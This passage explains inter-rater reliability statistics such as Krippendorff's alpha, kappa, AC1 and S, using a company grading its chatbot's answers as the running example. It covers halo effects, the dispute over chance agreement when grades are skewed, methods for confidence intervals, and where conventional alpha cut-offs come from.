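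The study's filter adds a further source of agreement. When a grader decided that a student had made no serious attempt, every other criterion got its lowest value. Responses passed the filter in 94% of cases. In a hypothetical task with six yes-or-no criteria, if both graders reject the same 6% of responses and toss coins on every criterion for the rest, alpha is 0.06 for each criterion but 0.26 for the total. These graders agree only about which students didn't try, but that agreement affects all six criteria at once. In the study, graders also disagreed about the filter, with alphas between 0.15 and 0.89, so its actual effect is hard to estimate.

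The total scores can still be reliable. A university that uses them only to rank students needs to know their alpha and may accept that some disagreements cancel out. A teacher who tells a student that the essay lacked a clear conclusion relies on a single criterion, and alpha for that criterion was 0.04 in the Nudging task. Baumartz and colleagues trace much of that low figure to one grader, who also stands out in the pairwise alphas. The company likewise relies on a single criterion if it uses clarity scores to decide what to fix in its model.

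### When one impression colours every grade

Before the swap, each grader's sourcing grades rose and fell exactly with that grader's fluency grades. Whenever A or B gave an answer a 5 for fluency, that grader also gave it a 2 for sourcing, although the two often disagreed about which answers deserved the higher grades. This is the pattern of a *halo effect*, in which a grader's overall impression of an answer determines every grade they give it.

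In the formula, a halo corresponds to a high value of q. It removes the main benefit of a long rubric, since six grades that repeat one impression carry little more information than one grade. Janson and Olsson's multivariate coefficient can't detect a halo because it does not depend on the correlations between criteria, so it is the same before and after the swap.

A simple check is to compare the correlation between two criteria within one grader to the same correlation across graders. In the example, A's fluency grades have a correlation of 1 with A's sourcing grades and 0 with B's sourcing grades. If fluent answers were better sourced, and both graders could see it, the two correlations would be similar. A large gap suggests that the link between the criteria comes from the individual grader rather than from the answers.

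This check fails when the graders share the same impression. Suppose both find an answer convincing because it is long and confident, and give it high grades for fluency, accuracy and sourcing. Alpha is then high on every criterion, and the correlations within and between graders are similar, even though neither grader may have looked at a source. To address this problem, Rao and Callison-Burch included chatbot replies in their test conversations that are false but naturally written, so a judge who relies on one overall impression will get at least one criterion wrong. The company could plant similar answers among its own, such as a fluent one with invented sources and a clumsy one with excellent sources, and check whether graders score fluency and sourcing differently.

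Graders can also grade all the answers on one criterion before starting the next, ideally without seeing their earlier grades. Rao and Callison-Burch apply the same idea to LLM judges by asking about each criterion in a separate request. There is little evidence that this improves agreement. Baumartz and colleagues tried single-criterion requests for one of their tasks. When an LLM replaced a human grader, these requests raised the best alpha slightly for coherence, but for the number of arguments none of them matched the agreement of the all-human panel. Agreement is also an incomplete test of the method, because removing a halo effect that all the graders share should lower alpha on some criteria while making the grades more accurate.

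## What counts as chance agreement, and the dispute over skewed grades

In the study of scientific reviews, 84.7% agreement produced a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, while another coefficient came to 0.81. Both use the same formula:

coefficient = (p_a − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

These coefficients use the same observed agreement, p_a, and differ only in p_e, the agreement expected by chance. The choice of p_e hardly matters when graders use all the grades about equally, but it matters a great deal when grades are *skewed*, meaning that nearly all of them fall in one category. Grades for a good model are often skewed because most of its answers pass.

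Suppose two graders mark 100 answers as pass or fail. They both pass 94 answers and both fail one. Grader A fails three answers that B passes, and B fails two that A passes. The graders then mark 100 answers from a much worse model, and this time they both pass 48 and both fail 47. Percent agreement is 95% for both batches.

### Five ideas of chance

Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed **S** in 1954. It treats all available grades as equally likely. With pass and fail, chance agreement is always 1/2, so S is (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.90 for both batches. Hayes and Krippendorff count at least five reinventions of S with minor variations, and current software often lists it as the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. Its weakness is that chance agreement depends on how many grades are available, even if graders don't use them all. If the company adds a third option, "can't tell", and nobody chooses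 it, chance agreement falls to 1/3 and S rises to 0.925.

**Scott's pi** pools the two graders' grades and estimates the chance of each grade from how often it was given. In the first batch, 7 of the 200 grades are fails, or 3.5%, so chance agreement is 0.965² + 0.035² = 0.932 and pi is 0.26. Fleiss' K does the same for any number of graders. Fleiss called it kappa, which caused lasting confusion, and many programs still label it "Fleiss' kappa".

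**Cohen's kappa** calculates chance agreement from each grader's own distribution of grades. A fails 4% of the answers and B fails 3%, so chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.932, and kappa is also 0.26.

**Krippendorff's alpha** uses the same distribution as pi, with the small-sample correction. With 200 grades this changes little, and alpha is 0.264.

**AC1**, which Gwet proposed as an alternative to kappa, starts from the view that graders give only some of their grades at random. Gwet argues that the calculation should not treat every grade as if chance had produced it. For pass or fail grades, AC1 estimates the share of random grading from how evenly the grades are spread. An even split counts as fully random, and the 3.5% of fails gives 0.035 × 0.965/0.25 = 0.135. Two random grades match half of the time, so chance agreement is 0.068 and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068)/(1 − 0.068)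 = 0.946. With q grades, where π_k is the share of grade k, the formula is

p_e = (1/(q − 1)) × the sum of π_k(1 − π_k) over all grades

| Coefficient | Chance agreement, 94 passes and 1 fail | Value | Chance agreement, 48 passes and 47 fails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Pi, K | 0.932 | 0.260 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Kappa | 0.932 | 0.260 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Alpha | 0.932 | 0.264 | 0.498 | 0.900 |
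| AC1 | 0.068 | 0.946 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

All five coefficients are 0.90 for the balanced batch, but they fall into two groups for the skewed one. AC1 rises and pi falls, because skew lowers AC1's chance agreement and raises pi's. With two grades, these two chance agreements always add up to 1. AC1's formula gives about 0.81 for the scientific reviews if correctness had two grades, so the second coefficient there was probably AC1.

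### Krippendorff's objection to kappa

Kappa and alpha are almost equal in this example because A and B are almost equally strict. When they are not, the two coefficients separate. Here are two panels, each with 100 answers and 60% agreement:

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 45 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 0.121 | 0.125 |
| Panel 2 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 0 | 0.252 | 0.125 |

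In panel 2, A is the lenient grader in all 40 disagreements, and kappa is twice as high as in panel 1. A passes 85% of the answers and B only 45%, so they would match less often by chance, which raises kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa is lower when graders agree on how often to use each grade and higher when they disagree systematically, even though systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliability. Alpha is the same for both panels because it doesn't depend on who gave which grade.

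Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds. Kappa moves the disagreement caused by graders' different leniency into the chance term, and whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. They give the example of an investor who consults an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst. The two will rarely agree, so their advice is not very reproducible, but when both say "buy", the investor has better reason to trust them than if two analysts of the same temperament had said it. To measure the reliability of a grading procedure that other people will carry out, Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha. The choice matters less with more graders. In a study of theirs with 18 graders, alpha and a version of it that uses each grader's own distribution never differed by more than a few thousandths.

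### The charge against alpha

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The first is the skewed case, in which kappa can be low despite high agreement because chance agreement is also high. The second is the effect of unequal leniency just shown. Gwet notes that the first paradox applies to any coefficient that calculates chance agreement as pi or alpha does.

Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, turned the complaint into a general theory. They examined 22 coefficients, identified 24 assumptions behind them, and illustrated these with 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities. Their case against alpha has four steps:

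1. Agreement is due to chance only when graders guess.
2. Alpha's chance agreement is the amount that graders would produce if they guessed deliberately and as much as possible.
3. Real graders guess reluctantly, and only when an item is difficult.
4. When nearly all answers are good, alpha therefore treats honest agreement about good answers as luck, and its value collapses.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, illustrate the second step with marbles. For each answer, two graders each draw a marble from a container with two colours. If the colours match, both grade at random without reading the answer, and if not, both grade honestly. If the marble colours were in the same proportions as the grades in the skewed batch, they would match 93% of the time, so the graders would read only about seven of the 100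 answers, which is not how people grade.

The third step is plausible, and the fourth follows if the second is right. The second is the weak one, because alpha's formula can also be interpreted in a way that involves no guessing. If we shuffle a batch's 200 grades randomly over its 100 answers, two to each, the two grades will differ on an average of 6.8 answers in the skewed batch and 50.2 in the balanced one. The real graders differed on five answers in each batch. Alpha is one minus the ratio of real to shuffled disagreements, so it is 1 − 5/6.8 for the skewed batch and 1 − 5/50.2 for the balanced one.

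On this reading, the shuffle only sets alpha's zero point. Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish alpha's zero, where grades have no relation to the items, from kappa's zero, which is defined by the graders' independence. The 93% is then not an estimate of how many agreements were lucky, and Zhao and colleagues are right that it would be a very poor one. The disagreement is about whether a chance correction should set a zero point or estimate the number of lucky agreements.

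### What skewed grades can show

Krippendorff defends alpha by arguing that skewed data contain little evidence about whether graders can tell items apart. In *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011), he proposes reporting alpha with two measures of how much of this evidence the data contain, which are similar to the power of a statistical test.

In the skewed batch, for example, six answers got a fail from at least one grader, and only one of those got a fail from both. The 94 joint passes could come from two careful graders grading a good model, or from two people who pass nearly everything without looking. Only the fails can separate these explanations, and there are very few of them. If both graders had passed the answer they both failed, alpha would be −0.02. If they had instead both failed one more of the answers they both passed, it would be 0.42. Even the one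 joint fail is weak evidence, since about one random shuffle in ten produces at least one.

*How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) gives an extreme example of this. Three people estimate the years of experience of seven pilots. They give 20 ones and a single two, so they are unanimous about six of the pilots. Most people would call that excellent agreement, as Quarfoot and Levine do, but alpha is exactly 0. Wherever a shuffle puts the single two, one pilot gets two ones and a two, so the shuffled grades always disagree as much as the real ones.

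Artstein and Poesio show algebraically what pi and kappa measure in such cases. Let δ be the share of items that both graders put in the rare category, and ε half the share on which they differ. If the graders use the rare grade equally often, then

π = κ = δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − (δ + ε))

The first term is the share of one grader's rare grades that the other grader also gave, and the second is small when disagreement is rare. In the skewed batch, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.025, so pi is 0.286 − 0.026 = 0.26. Alpha is pi plus a small-sample term, so for a skewed pass or fail criterion it is close to the graders' agreement about fails alone.

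AC1 and S have the opposite problem. The two people who each pass 90% of answers at random get an alpha of 0 on average, but an S of 0.64 and an AC1 of 0.78. Artstein's two searchers, whose marks never overlapped, get an AC1 of 0.98. In the skewed batch, AC1 is 0.95, but it would average 0.93 if both graders passed 96.5% of the answers at random. A reader who sees only the 0.95 can't tell how close it is to the average for random grading.

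Krippendorff also disputes whether AC1 corrects for chance at all, because its p_e equals the expected agreement only when expected agreement and expected disagreement are equal. With two grades, that requires an even split.

The defence also limits what a low alpha can show. If the data provide little evidence about whether the graders can recognize a bad answer, an alpha of 0.26 from a batch with six failed answers means that the company has not shown its graders to be reliable, but it is not good evidence that they are careless.

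### Feng and Zhao's rejoinder

In *Do Not Force Agreement*, Feng and Zhao (2016) respond to a critique by Krippendorff in the same journal. They first reject his definition of reliability as the ability to rely on data for a purpose. For them, reliability is graders' ability to give consistent results. This difference explains much of the dispute, because graders who pass the same 94 answers are consistent, but someone who wants to find bad answers cannot rely on their grades.

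Next, they argue that chance agreement should rise with difficulty, because people guess more on hard items. Alpha's chance agreement falls instead, because harder items produce more errors, and errors spread the grades more evenly, which makes two random grades less likely to match. This is a fair objection if alpha's chance term is taken as an estimate of guessing, but it doesn't apply to the shuffle, which doesn't estimate guessing.

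Feng and Zhao correctly point out that high agreement and low alpha can occur together even when the data meet Krippendorff's own criterion for adequate information. This need not be a paradox. If the company graded 10,000 answers with the same proportions, there would be 9,400 joint passes, 100 joint fails and 500 disagreements. Alpha would still be 0.26, but it would be based on 600 answers that at least one grader failed, instead of six. The graders would agree on only one in six of those answers, so the low alpha would be a finding about the graders or the instructions.

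Feng and Zhao's last complaint is that alpha favors small samples, because it falls as the sample grows when everything else is equal. The effect is small and comes entirely from the small-sample term, which adds 0.004 in the skewed batch and would add about 0.015 with 25 answers in the same proportions. The reason for the term is that alpha then averages exactly 0 over all the ways to shuffle a fixed set of grades, whatever the sample size. Pi averages −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of grades, which is −0.053 for ten answers and two graders.

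### Testing the coefficients on bar lengths

Most of this argument relies on formulas and invented examples. The 2022 experiment by Zhao and colleagues tested the coefficients on real people's judgements. More than 300 people in 53 cities looked at bars on a screen and picked the longest. The researchers knew which choices were right because they had set the lengths. They collected 9,950 pairs of judgements and resampled them into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each.

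The sessions varied in three ways. There were two, four, six or eight bars to choose from. The difference between the two longest bars ranged from one pixel, which is very hard to see, to eight. The right answers were split 50–50, 75–25 or 99–1 between the two main categories.

To calculate the true reliability of a session, Zhao and colleagues reasoned that people would only ever guess between the two longest bars. A pair of guessers who agree will then be wrong half of the time, so the number of lucky agreements is twice the number of wrong agreements. True reliability is the observed agreement minus these lucky ones. It averaged 0.555. The table gives each coefficient's average value, its average distance from true reliability, and how much of the variance in true reliability it explains:

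| Coefficient | Average value | Average error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.685 | 0.130 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.600 | 0.093 | 0.72 |
| S | 0.556 | 0.096 | 0.69 |
| Alpha | 0.241 | 0.323 | 0.31 |

Pi and kappa gave practically the same values as alpha, and skew caused most of the error in all three. Alpha averaged 0.374 in the 50–50 sessions and 0.045 in the 99–1 sessions, although true reliability was almost the same, at 0.550 and 0.560. S rose from 0.40 with two bars to 0.64 with eight, although true reliability barely changed. Feng and Zhao had earlier argued from a simulation in which AC1's chance agreement rose strongly with difficulty, but in the experiment the two were practically unrelated.

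Zhao and colleagues conclude that percent agreement and AC1 deserve more trust and that alpha should be treated with more caution. They acknowledge as limitations that all the judgements in their study were visual, that each session had only two graders, and that most of the extra categories were nearly empty.

### Do bar lengths tell us about graded answers?

The experiment's definition of true reliability matters more than any of these limits. With two bars, people who disagree are always one right and one wrong. Subtracting twice the wrong agreements from all the agreements leaves the share of pairs who were both right minus the share who were both wrong, and this always equals

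2 × average accuracy − 1

True reliability in this experiment is therefore accuracy on another scale, and 0.555 means that people picked the right bar about 78% of the time. (The conversion is approximate with more than two bars, but people chose the short bars in under 3% of cases.) Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* that true reliability was highly correlated with correct judgements, and they count this in its favour. But most of the literature calls accuracy "validity", and none of the coefficients is meant to measure it.

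This explains why alpha was low, averaging 0.373, even with two bars and an even split. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, alpha for evenly split grades is the square of (2 × accuracy − 1), because two noisy judges agree with each other less than each agrees with the truth. True reliability had a standard deviation of 0.248 across the sessions, so its square should average about 0.37, almost exactly alpha's average. In these sessions, alpha was on a different scale from the target, which can explain the gap without assuming that alpha overestimated guessing.

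The near-zero alpha was better justified in the 99–1 sessions. Suppose a grader is right 78% of the time and marks 1,000 answers, of which ten are bad. The grader fails about eight of the bad answers and 218 of the good ones. Fewer than 4% of the fails are correct, so the grader's list of failed answers would be almost useless. Alpha for two such graders is about 0.02. Their percent agreement is 66% and their true reliability is 0.56, the same as they would be with 500 bad answers.

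The definition also fails when graders' guesses favor one grade. If both graders pass all 1,000 answers without reading them, they are both right 99% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so the formula gives a true reliability of 0.98. This could not easily happen in the experiment because nobody told the participants how the right answers were distributed, and Zhao and colleagues suggest studying expectations about that distribution in future work. But people who grade a good model's answers soon learn that nearly all of them pass, so two tired graders will both guess "pass" and agree.

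Shared mistakes cause another problem. The experiment treats each wrong agreement as a sign of guessing and assumes that an equal number of correct agreements came from luck. But two graders who both believe a popular myth are not guessing when they pass an answer that repeats it. For graded answers, there is usually no answer key to reveal the shared mistake.

If graders actually read the answers, make independent mistakes, and err about as often on good answers as on bad ones, percent agreement is a good guide to how often they are right, even when the grades are skewed. Alpha is a poor guide to that, but a much better guide to whether a second grader would also fail an answer that the first one failed.

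### Skew on ordered scales

The problem also arises with grades other than pass or fail. Quarfoot and Levine had eight experts, including mathematicians and teachers, rate 12 geometry problems from 1 to 9 on 14 criteria. They chose problems that varied widely in difficulty, and the coefficients roughly agreed on that criterion. For authenticity, where the grades bunched together, the values ranged from 0.11 to 0.74 depending on the coefficient. This is to be expected when the same items are graded on many criteria, since no set of items can be well spread on all of them. With only 12 problems, the individual values are very uncertain.

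Quarfoot and Levine also simulated eight graders scoring 100 items on a nine-point scale. They drew the first grader's scores from one of six distributions and scattered the other seven graders' scores around them in the same way each time. Interval alpha ranged from 0.43 for a very skewed distribution to 0.94 for one with most scores at the two ends. AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered grades, stayed between 0.87 and 0.92. They conclude that alpha is difficult to trust.

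The same numbers look less arbitrary if interval alpha is read as the share of variance that comes from the items. The first grader's scores have a variance of about 0.7 in the skewed distribution and about 11 in the other, while the scatter has a variance of about 1. That share is therefore roughly 0.4 for the skewed distribution and 0.9 for the other. Graders who are usually within a point of each other can rank items that span the whole scale, but not items that nearly all deserve a 1 or a 2. Alpha reflects this difference, but AC2 mostly doesn't.

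The simulation also included graders who ignored the items and chose evenly among all nine scores. Their alpha was consistently near zero, while their Brennan–Prediger coefficient stayed fairly close, between −0.09 and 0.09. Guessing would be much harder to detect with AC2 if graders mostly chose the most common score, as the pass or fail example shows.

### What to report when grades are skewed

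Zhao and colleagues recommended in 2024 that researchers report at least two coefficients suited to their situation. They also mention that some researchers now report only percent agreement, citing the 2022 experiment. That goes too far, because random grading can produce high percent agreement even after subtracting about 15 points, as their rule of thumb suggests. The subtraction lowers the skewed batch's 95% to 80%, but two people who each passed 96.5% of the answers at random would still get 78%.

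For two graders and a pass or fail criterion, the counts are the best thing to report, because readers can calculate any coefficient from them. The company might write: "Two graders agreed on 95 of 100 answers (94 passes, 1 fail). Grader A alone failed three, and grader B alone failed two. Nominal alpha is 0.26." With more graders or grades, the coincidence matrix serves the same purpose.

The company should also report the agreement on each grade separately, which is the diagonal cell of the coincidence matrix divided by its row total. In the skewed batch this is 2/7 = 0.29 for fails and 188/193 = 0.97 for passes. Reporting both makes the dispute much less confusing, because readers can see that the graders agree about passes but not about fails. If it also reports S or AC1, it should name the coefficient, state the number of possible grades, and not judge the value by a standard meant for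 alpha.

Which figure matters most depends on how the grades will be used. If the company wants to send failed answers to its engineers for repair, the 0.29 and the alpha of 0.26 matter most, because whether five of the six answers make the list depends on who graded them. If it only wants to say that most answers are acceptable, the 94 joint passes support that, provided it has other evidence that the graders were reading the answers, such as their grades on control answers with known errors.

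Adding more bad answers to the sample would help most. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff recommends that each category be common enough in the sample to produce at least five chance agreements. When 3.5% of grades are fails, that takes 5/0.035², or about 4,100 answers, compared with 20 if half of the grades were fails. Grading thousands of answers twice is expensive, so the company can instead build a second batch that mixes ordinary answers with many suspected failures, taken for example from customer complaints, so that graders can't assume either result.

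This batch has enough bad answers for alpha to show whether the company's graders can recognize them. This alpha does not replace the one for ordinary answers, and it will be too high if the complaints mostly concern obvious errors. The company should therefore report both alphas, with the share of fails in each batch.

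## How precise an alpha is, and how high it should be

One more joint fail would have raised alpha for the skewed batch from 0.26 to 0.42. Any alpha can shift like this to some extent, because it is calculated from a sample of items. The company wants to know how well people agree on all the answers its model will write, but it has only seen them grade a few dozen. The graders are usually a sample too, since other people could have done the work.

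Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of studies. Nobody knows the theoretical distribution of alpha, as Hayes and Krippendorff point out, so most methods use a *bootstrap*, in which a program draws many random samples from the study's data, recalculates alpha for each, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Bootstrap methods differ in what the program draws.

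### Three ways to calculate an interval

**Drawing pairs of grades.** Hayes and Krippendorff's 40 newspaper articles have 159 grades, which form 239 pairs of grades on the same article. Their program works like this:

1. List all 239 pairs.
2. Draw 239 pairs from the list at random, with replacement, whichever articles they come from. Weight them to allow for the different numbers of grades per article.
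3. Calculate D_o from the drawn pairs, and divide it by the original D_e to get a new alpha.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha*, Krippendorff (2006) justifies drawing pairs by saying that alpha measures the reliability of data, not of graders. He keeps the expected disagreement, D_e, fixed because it is generally more stable than the observed disagreement, D_o. He revised the algorithm in 2016 after a student noticed odd results with very sparse data (*Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation*, 2016). The web-based *K-Alpha Calculator* also follows Hayes and Krippendorff's approach.

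The program draws whole items with replacement. For a study of 40 articles, it draws 40 articles, keeps all the grades on each, and recalculates D_o, D_e and alpha from the drawn articles. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) uses this method for Cohen's kappa, with 5,000 draws of 104 whole reviews. The researchers chose those reviews deliberately rather than at random, so they apply the resulting interval only to that set.

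**Leaving out one item at a time.** The *jackknife* involves no random draws. Hughes applies it to the analytical estimator, his preferred alternative to the usual alpha formula. When every item has n grades, the steps are:

1. Calculate θ, which is n times the variance of the items' average grades, divided by the average variance within items. The estimate of alpha is (θ − 1)/(θ + n − 1), so with four graders a θ of 13 gives 12/16 = 0.75.
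2. Take the logarithm of θ, which is closer to a normal distribution.
3. Recalculate log θ without each of the a items in turn. For each item, multiply the full log θ by a, and subtract (a − 1) times the log θ without that item. Hughes calls the result a pseudovalue.
4. Divide the variance of the pseudovalues by a, and take the square root. This is the standard error.
5. Go up and down from log θ by the standard error times the critical value of a t distribution with a − 1 degrees of freedom. Convert both ends back to alpha.

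For instance, if the interval for θ runs from 5 to 34, the interval for alpha runs from 0.50 to 0.89. It extends further below 0.75 than above it, which makes sense because alpha can't exceed 1.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

Researchers can test a confidence interval by simulation because they set the true alpha themselves. The interval's *coverage* is the share of simulated studies in which it contains the true alpha. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

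| What the program draws | Simulation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, D_e fixed | Zapf and colleagues, 100 items | Median 60% |
| Pairs, D_e fixed | Hughes (2021) | 74% |
| Whole items, D_e recalculated | Zapf and colleagues, 50 to 200 items | Close to 95% |
| Whole items, D_e recalculated | Hughes (2022), 4 to 16 items | Much too low |
| Whole items, D_e fixed | Hughes (2022), 4 to 16 items | Good for low alphas, then falls quickly |
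| Nothing (jackknife) | Hughes (2022), 4 to 16 items | Very close to 95% |

Hughes and Zapf's team reach different conclusions about whole-item resampling mostly because their studies differ in size. In the simulations by Zapf's team, the median coverage got closer to 95% as the number of items grew, and coverage was lower with three graders than with five or ten. With very few items, drawing with replacement repeats so many of them that the new samples vary too little. For example, four draws from four items produce fewer than three different items on average.

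Hughes changed his advice for the same reason. In a 2021 paper, he recommended drawing whole items with D_e fixed and reported that this worked well in many situations. A year later, he described the method's coverage in small samples as "abysmal". He calls it the customary method and attributes it to Krippendorff, although Krippendorff's own algorithm draws pairs.

The jackknife gives wider intervals in small studies. For the four-by-twelve data with nominal grades, Hughes gets 0.46 to 1.00 from whole items with D_e fixed, and 0.23 to 0.95 from the jackknife. He tested the jackknife's coverage only on numerical grades, so its accuracy for these data is less certain. The choice of method matters little in large studies. For a year of daily air-pollution readings from seven monitors, the two intervals were 0.841 to 0.875 and 0.835 to 0.880.

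For a company with 50 or more answers, drawing whole items and recalculating both terms is a reasonable default. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable. *Comment on “K-Alpha Calculator”* gives an example in which two runs of the calculator on the same data produced intervals of 0.231 to 0.483 and 0.270 to 0.484, because it doesn't fix a seed.

### Why drawing pairs fails

The pairs of grades on one item are not independent. In the four-by-twelve data, item 6 received four different grades, which makes six disagreeing pairs, but all six come from one confusing answer. Another sample of answers might easily have contained nothing like it.

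When a program draws whole items, it misses item 6 in 35% of the samples, which reflects this possibility. When it draws pairs, it misses item 6 only if none of the 55 draws picks any of that item's six pairs, which happens 0.2% of the time. With D_e fixed in both cases, the standard deviation of the resampled alphas is therefore only about 0.07 for pairs, compared with 0.13 for whole items. Drawing pairs understates the uncertainty more as the number of graders grows, because ten graders produce 45 pairs per item and the program treats each pair as separate evidence.

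With only two graders, every item has one pair, so this problem disappears. Keeping D_e fixed can still distort the interval, though, and can make it too wide as well as too narrow. In the skewed batch, the graders both failed one of the 100 answers and disagreed on five. With D_e fixed, only the number of disagreements affects alpha, and the interval is −0.47 to 0.85. With D_e recalculated for each sample, it is −0.04 to 0.66. The joint fail is missing from 37% of these samples, and alpha is then zero or slightly negative. The calculation with a fixed D_e can't detect this dependence on a single answer, which is the batch's main weakness.

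### Drawing single grades

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) measure how consistently a model labels texts when the wording of its instructions changes. They treat each wording as a grader and calculate alpha. Their main text describes a bootstrap that resamples items, but according to the appendix, the program resamples single grades and reports the average of the resampled alphas as the estimate.

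A sample can then contain the same grade twice. If the program counts the copies as grades from two graders, those two agree perfectly. With V grades per text, two grades drawn from the same text are copies of one grade about one time in V, so the measured disagreement falls by a fraction of about 1/V and alpha rises by about (1 − α)/V. With ten wordings, an alpha of 0.60 would become 0.64. Barrie and colleagues also compare consecutive runs of one prompt, where V is 2. An alpha of 0.60 would then become 0.80, the value they use as a rough benchmark.

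A program that discards the copies avoids this inflation but not the second problem. With ten grades per text, nearly every text appears in every sample, so the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty that comes from the researchers' choice of texts. Drawing whole texts solves both problems.

### Few items and many graders

An interval shows how much alpha varies between studies, but alpha can also be too low on average. In Hughes's simulations, the shortfall was largest with few items and many graders, partly because expected disagreement includes pairs of grades on the same item.

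The formula for interval alpha shows how much these pairs matter. Its denominator estimates the total variance of the grades, but with a items and n graders it counts only a fraction of the variance between items, on average:

(an − n)/(an − 1)

For 64 grades, this fraction is 0.95 with 16 items, 0.89 with eight and 0.76 with four. If the true alpha is 0.50, this effect alone lowers the estimate to about 0.49, 0.47 and 0.43. The rest of the shortfall arises because alpha is calculated from a ratio of two noisy estimates, and the noise lowers its average further when there are few items.

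If the company can afford 64 grades, it learns more about agreement from 16 answers with four grades each than from four answers with 16 grades each. The bias makes agreement look worse than it is, and it becomes negligible as the number of items grows.

### Graders are a sample too

Resampling items, whole or in pairs, shows only how the same graders would agree on other items. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) states that the intervals for its ordinal alphas apply only to its three annotators.

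Gwet calculates both kinds of interval. He uses a formula for the uncertainty from the items. For the graders, he recalculates alpha without each grader in turn, and adds the resulting variance to that from the items. These are his results for the 40 articles:

| Distance function | Alpha | Interval for these five graders | Interval for graders in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.477 | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
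| Interval | 0.757 | 0.67 to 0.84 | 0.63 to 0.89 |

For nominal grades, the standard error is 0.068 when it accounts only for the articles and 0.119 when it also accounts for the graders. The graders therefore contribute about two thirds of the variance, and coding more articles would do little to reduce that part. Hayes and Krippendorff's interval, computed by drawing pairs, is 0.71 to 0.81 for an ordinal alpha of 0.760. It is a little over half as wide as Gwet's interval for the same five graders with interval distances, although the two alphas are almost equal.

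If graders A to D will grade all the company's answers, the narrower interval is enough. If the company plans to hire new graders and give them the same instructions, it needs the wider one. The wider interval is rough, because five graders are a small sample from which to estimate how much graders vary.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers commonly call data reliable when alpha is at least 0.800, and allow tentative conclusions when it is at least 0.667. Krippendorff set out these thresholds in the 1980 edition of his textbook *Content Analysis*. He and his colleagues had used them in a 1969 study of violence on television, and he suggested that they might serve as a guideline elsewhere. He gave no calculation for either number.

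Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" come from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch. They divided the range of kappa into steps of 0.2 to discuss an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they called the divisions arbitrary. Researchers later applied these labels to alpha too. Hughes uses a version of them for the four-by-twelve data but advises caution with any such scale, and the study of app reviews describes the cut-offs as conventions.

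The two systems also conflict. An alpha of 0.65 is "substantial" according to Landis and Koch, but too low even for tentative conclusions by the other standard. Details of the calculation can also change whether an alpha is high enough. *Comment on “K-Alpha Calculator”* describes 52 items with three grades each, for which one program gave an alpha of 0.655 and another gave 0.802. The programs handled ratio distances differently, and their results fell on opposite sides of both cut-offs.

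Small studies make the labels even less meaningful. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people graded seven items on a four-point scale, matching on five and differing by one point on two. Kappa was 0.53 with every mismatch counted equally, 0.63 with each mismatch weighted by its size, and 0.74 with each weighted by its size squared, so the choice of weighting changed the label from "moderate" to "substantial". One more match would have raised the last figure to 0.87. *Beyond Training* calls raw agreement the more transparent summary at this sample size.

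The 0.8 cut-off does not come from alpha's formula, and how much disagreement it allows depends on how common each grade is. For unordered grades, an alpha of 0.8 means that graders disagree a fifth as often as randomly paired grades would. That allows about ten disagreements per 100 answers when passes and fails are equally common, but fewer than two when only 3.5% of grades are fails.

### The probability of falling short

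Hayes and Krippendorff ask how likely it is that the true alpha lies below a minimum the researcher chose, rather than comparing a single alpha with a cut-off. They reject the more common test of whether alpha is above zero, because agreement can be clearly better than chance while the data are still too unreliable to use.

Their estimate, q, is the share of resampled alphas below the minimum. For the 40 articles, q is 0.0125 when the minimum is 0.70 and 0.947 when it is 0.80. A researcher who could accept 0.70 would run little risk with these data, but one who needed 0.80 should not use them.

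This is a better question, but q has the same flaw as the interval, because it comes from drawing pairs. Gwet's standard errors allow a rough comparison, assuming that the estimates are normally distributed and using interval distances:

| Minimum alpha | q from drawing pairs | These graders, from Gwet's errors | Graders in general, from Gwet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.947 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
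| 0.70 | 0.0125 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.67 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The risk of falling short of 0.70 rises from about one in 80 to one in 11 for the same graders, and to almost one in five for graders in general. With about 86 articles instead of 40, and the same alpha, the lower end of the interval for these graders would reach 0.70. The company can get a better estimate of this risk, q, by resampling whole items and calculating the share of resampled alphas that fall below its minimum.

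### Tying the minimum to the cost of error

Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, call the usual cut-offs largely arbitrary. They propose deriving the minimum alpha from the size of the errors that a study can tolerate.

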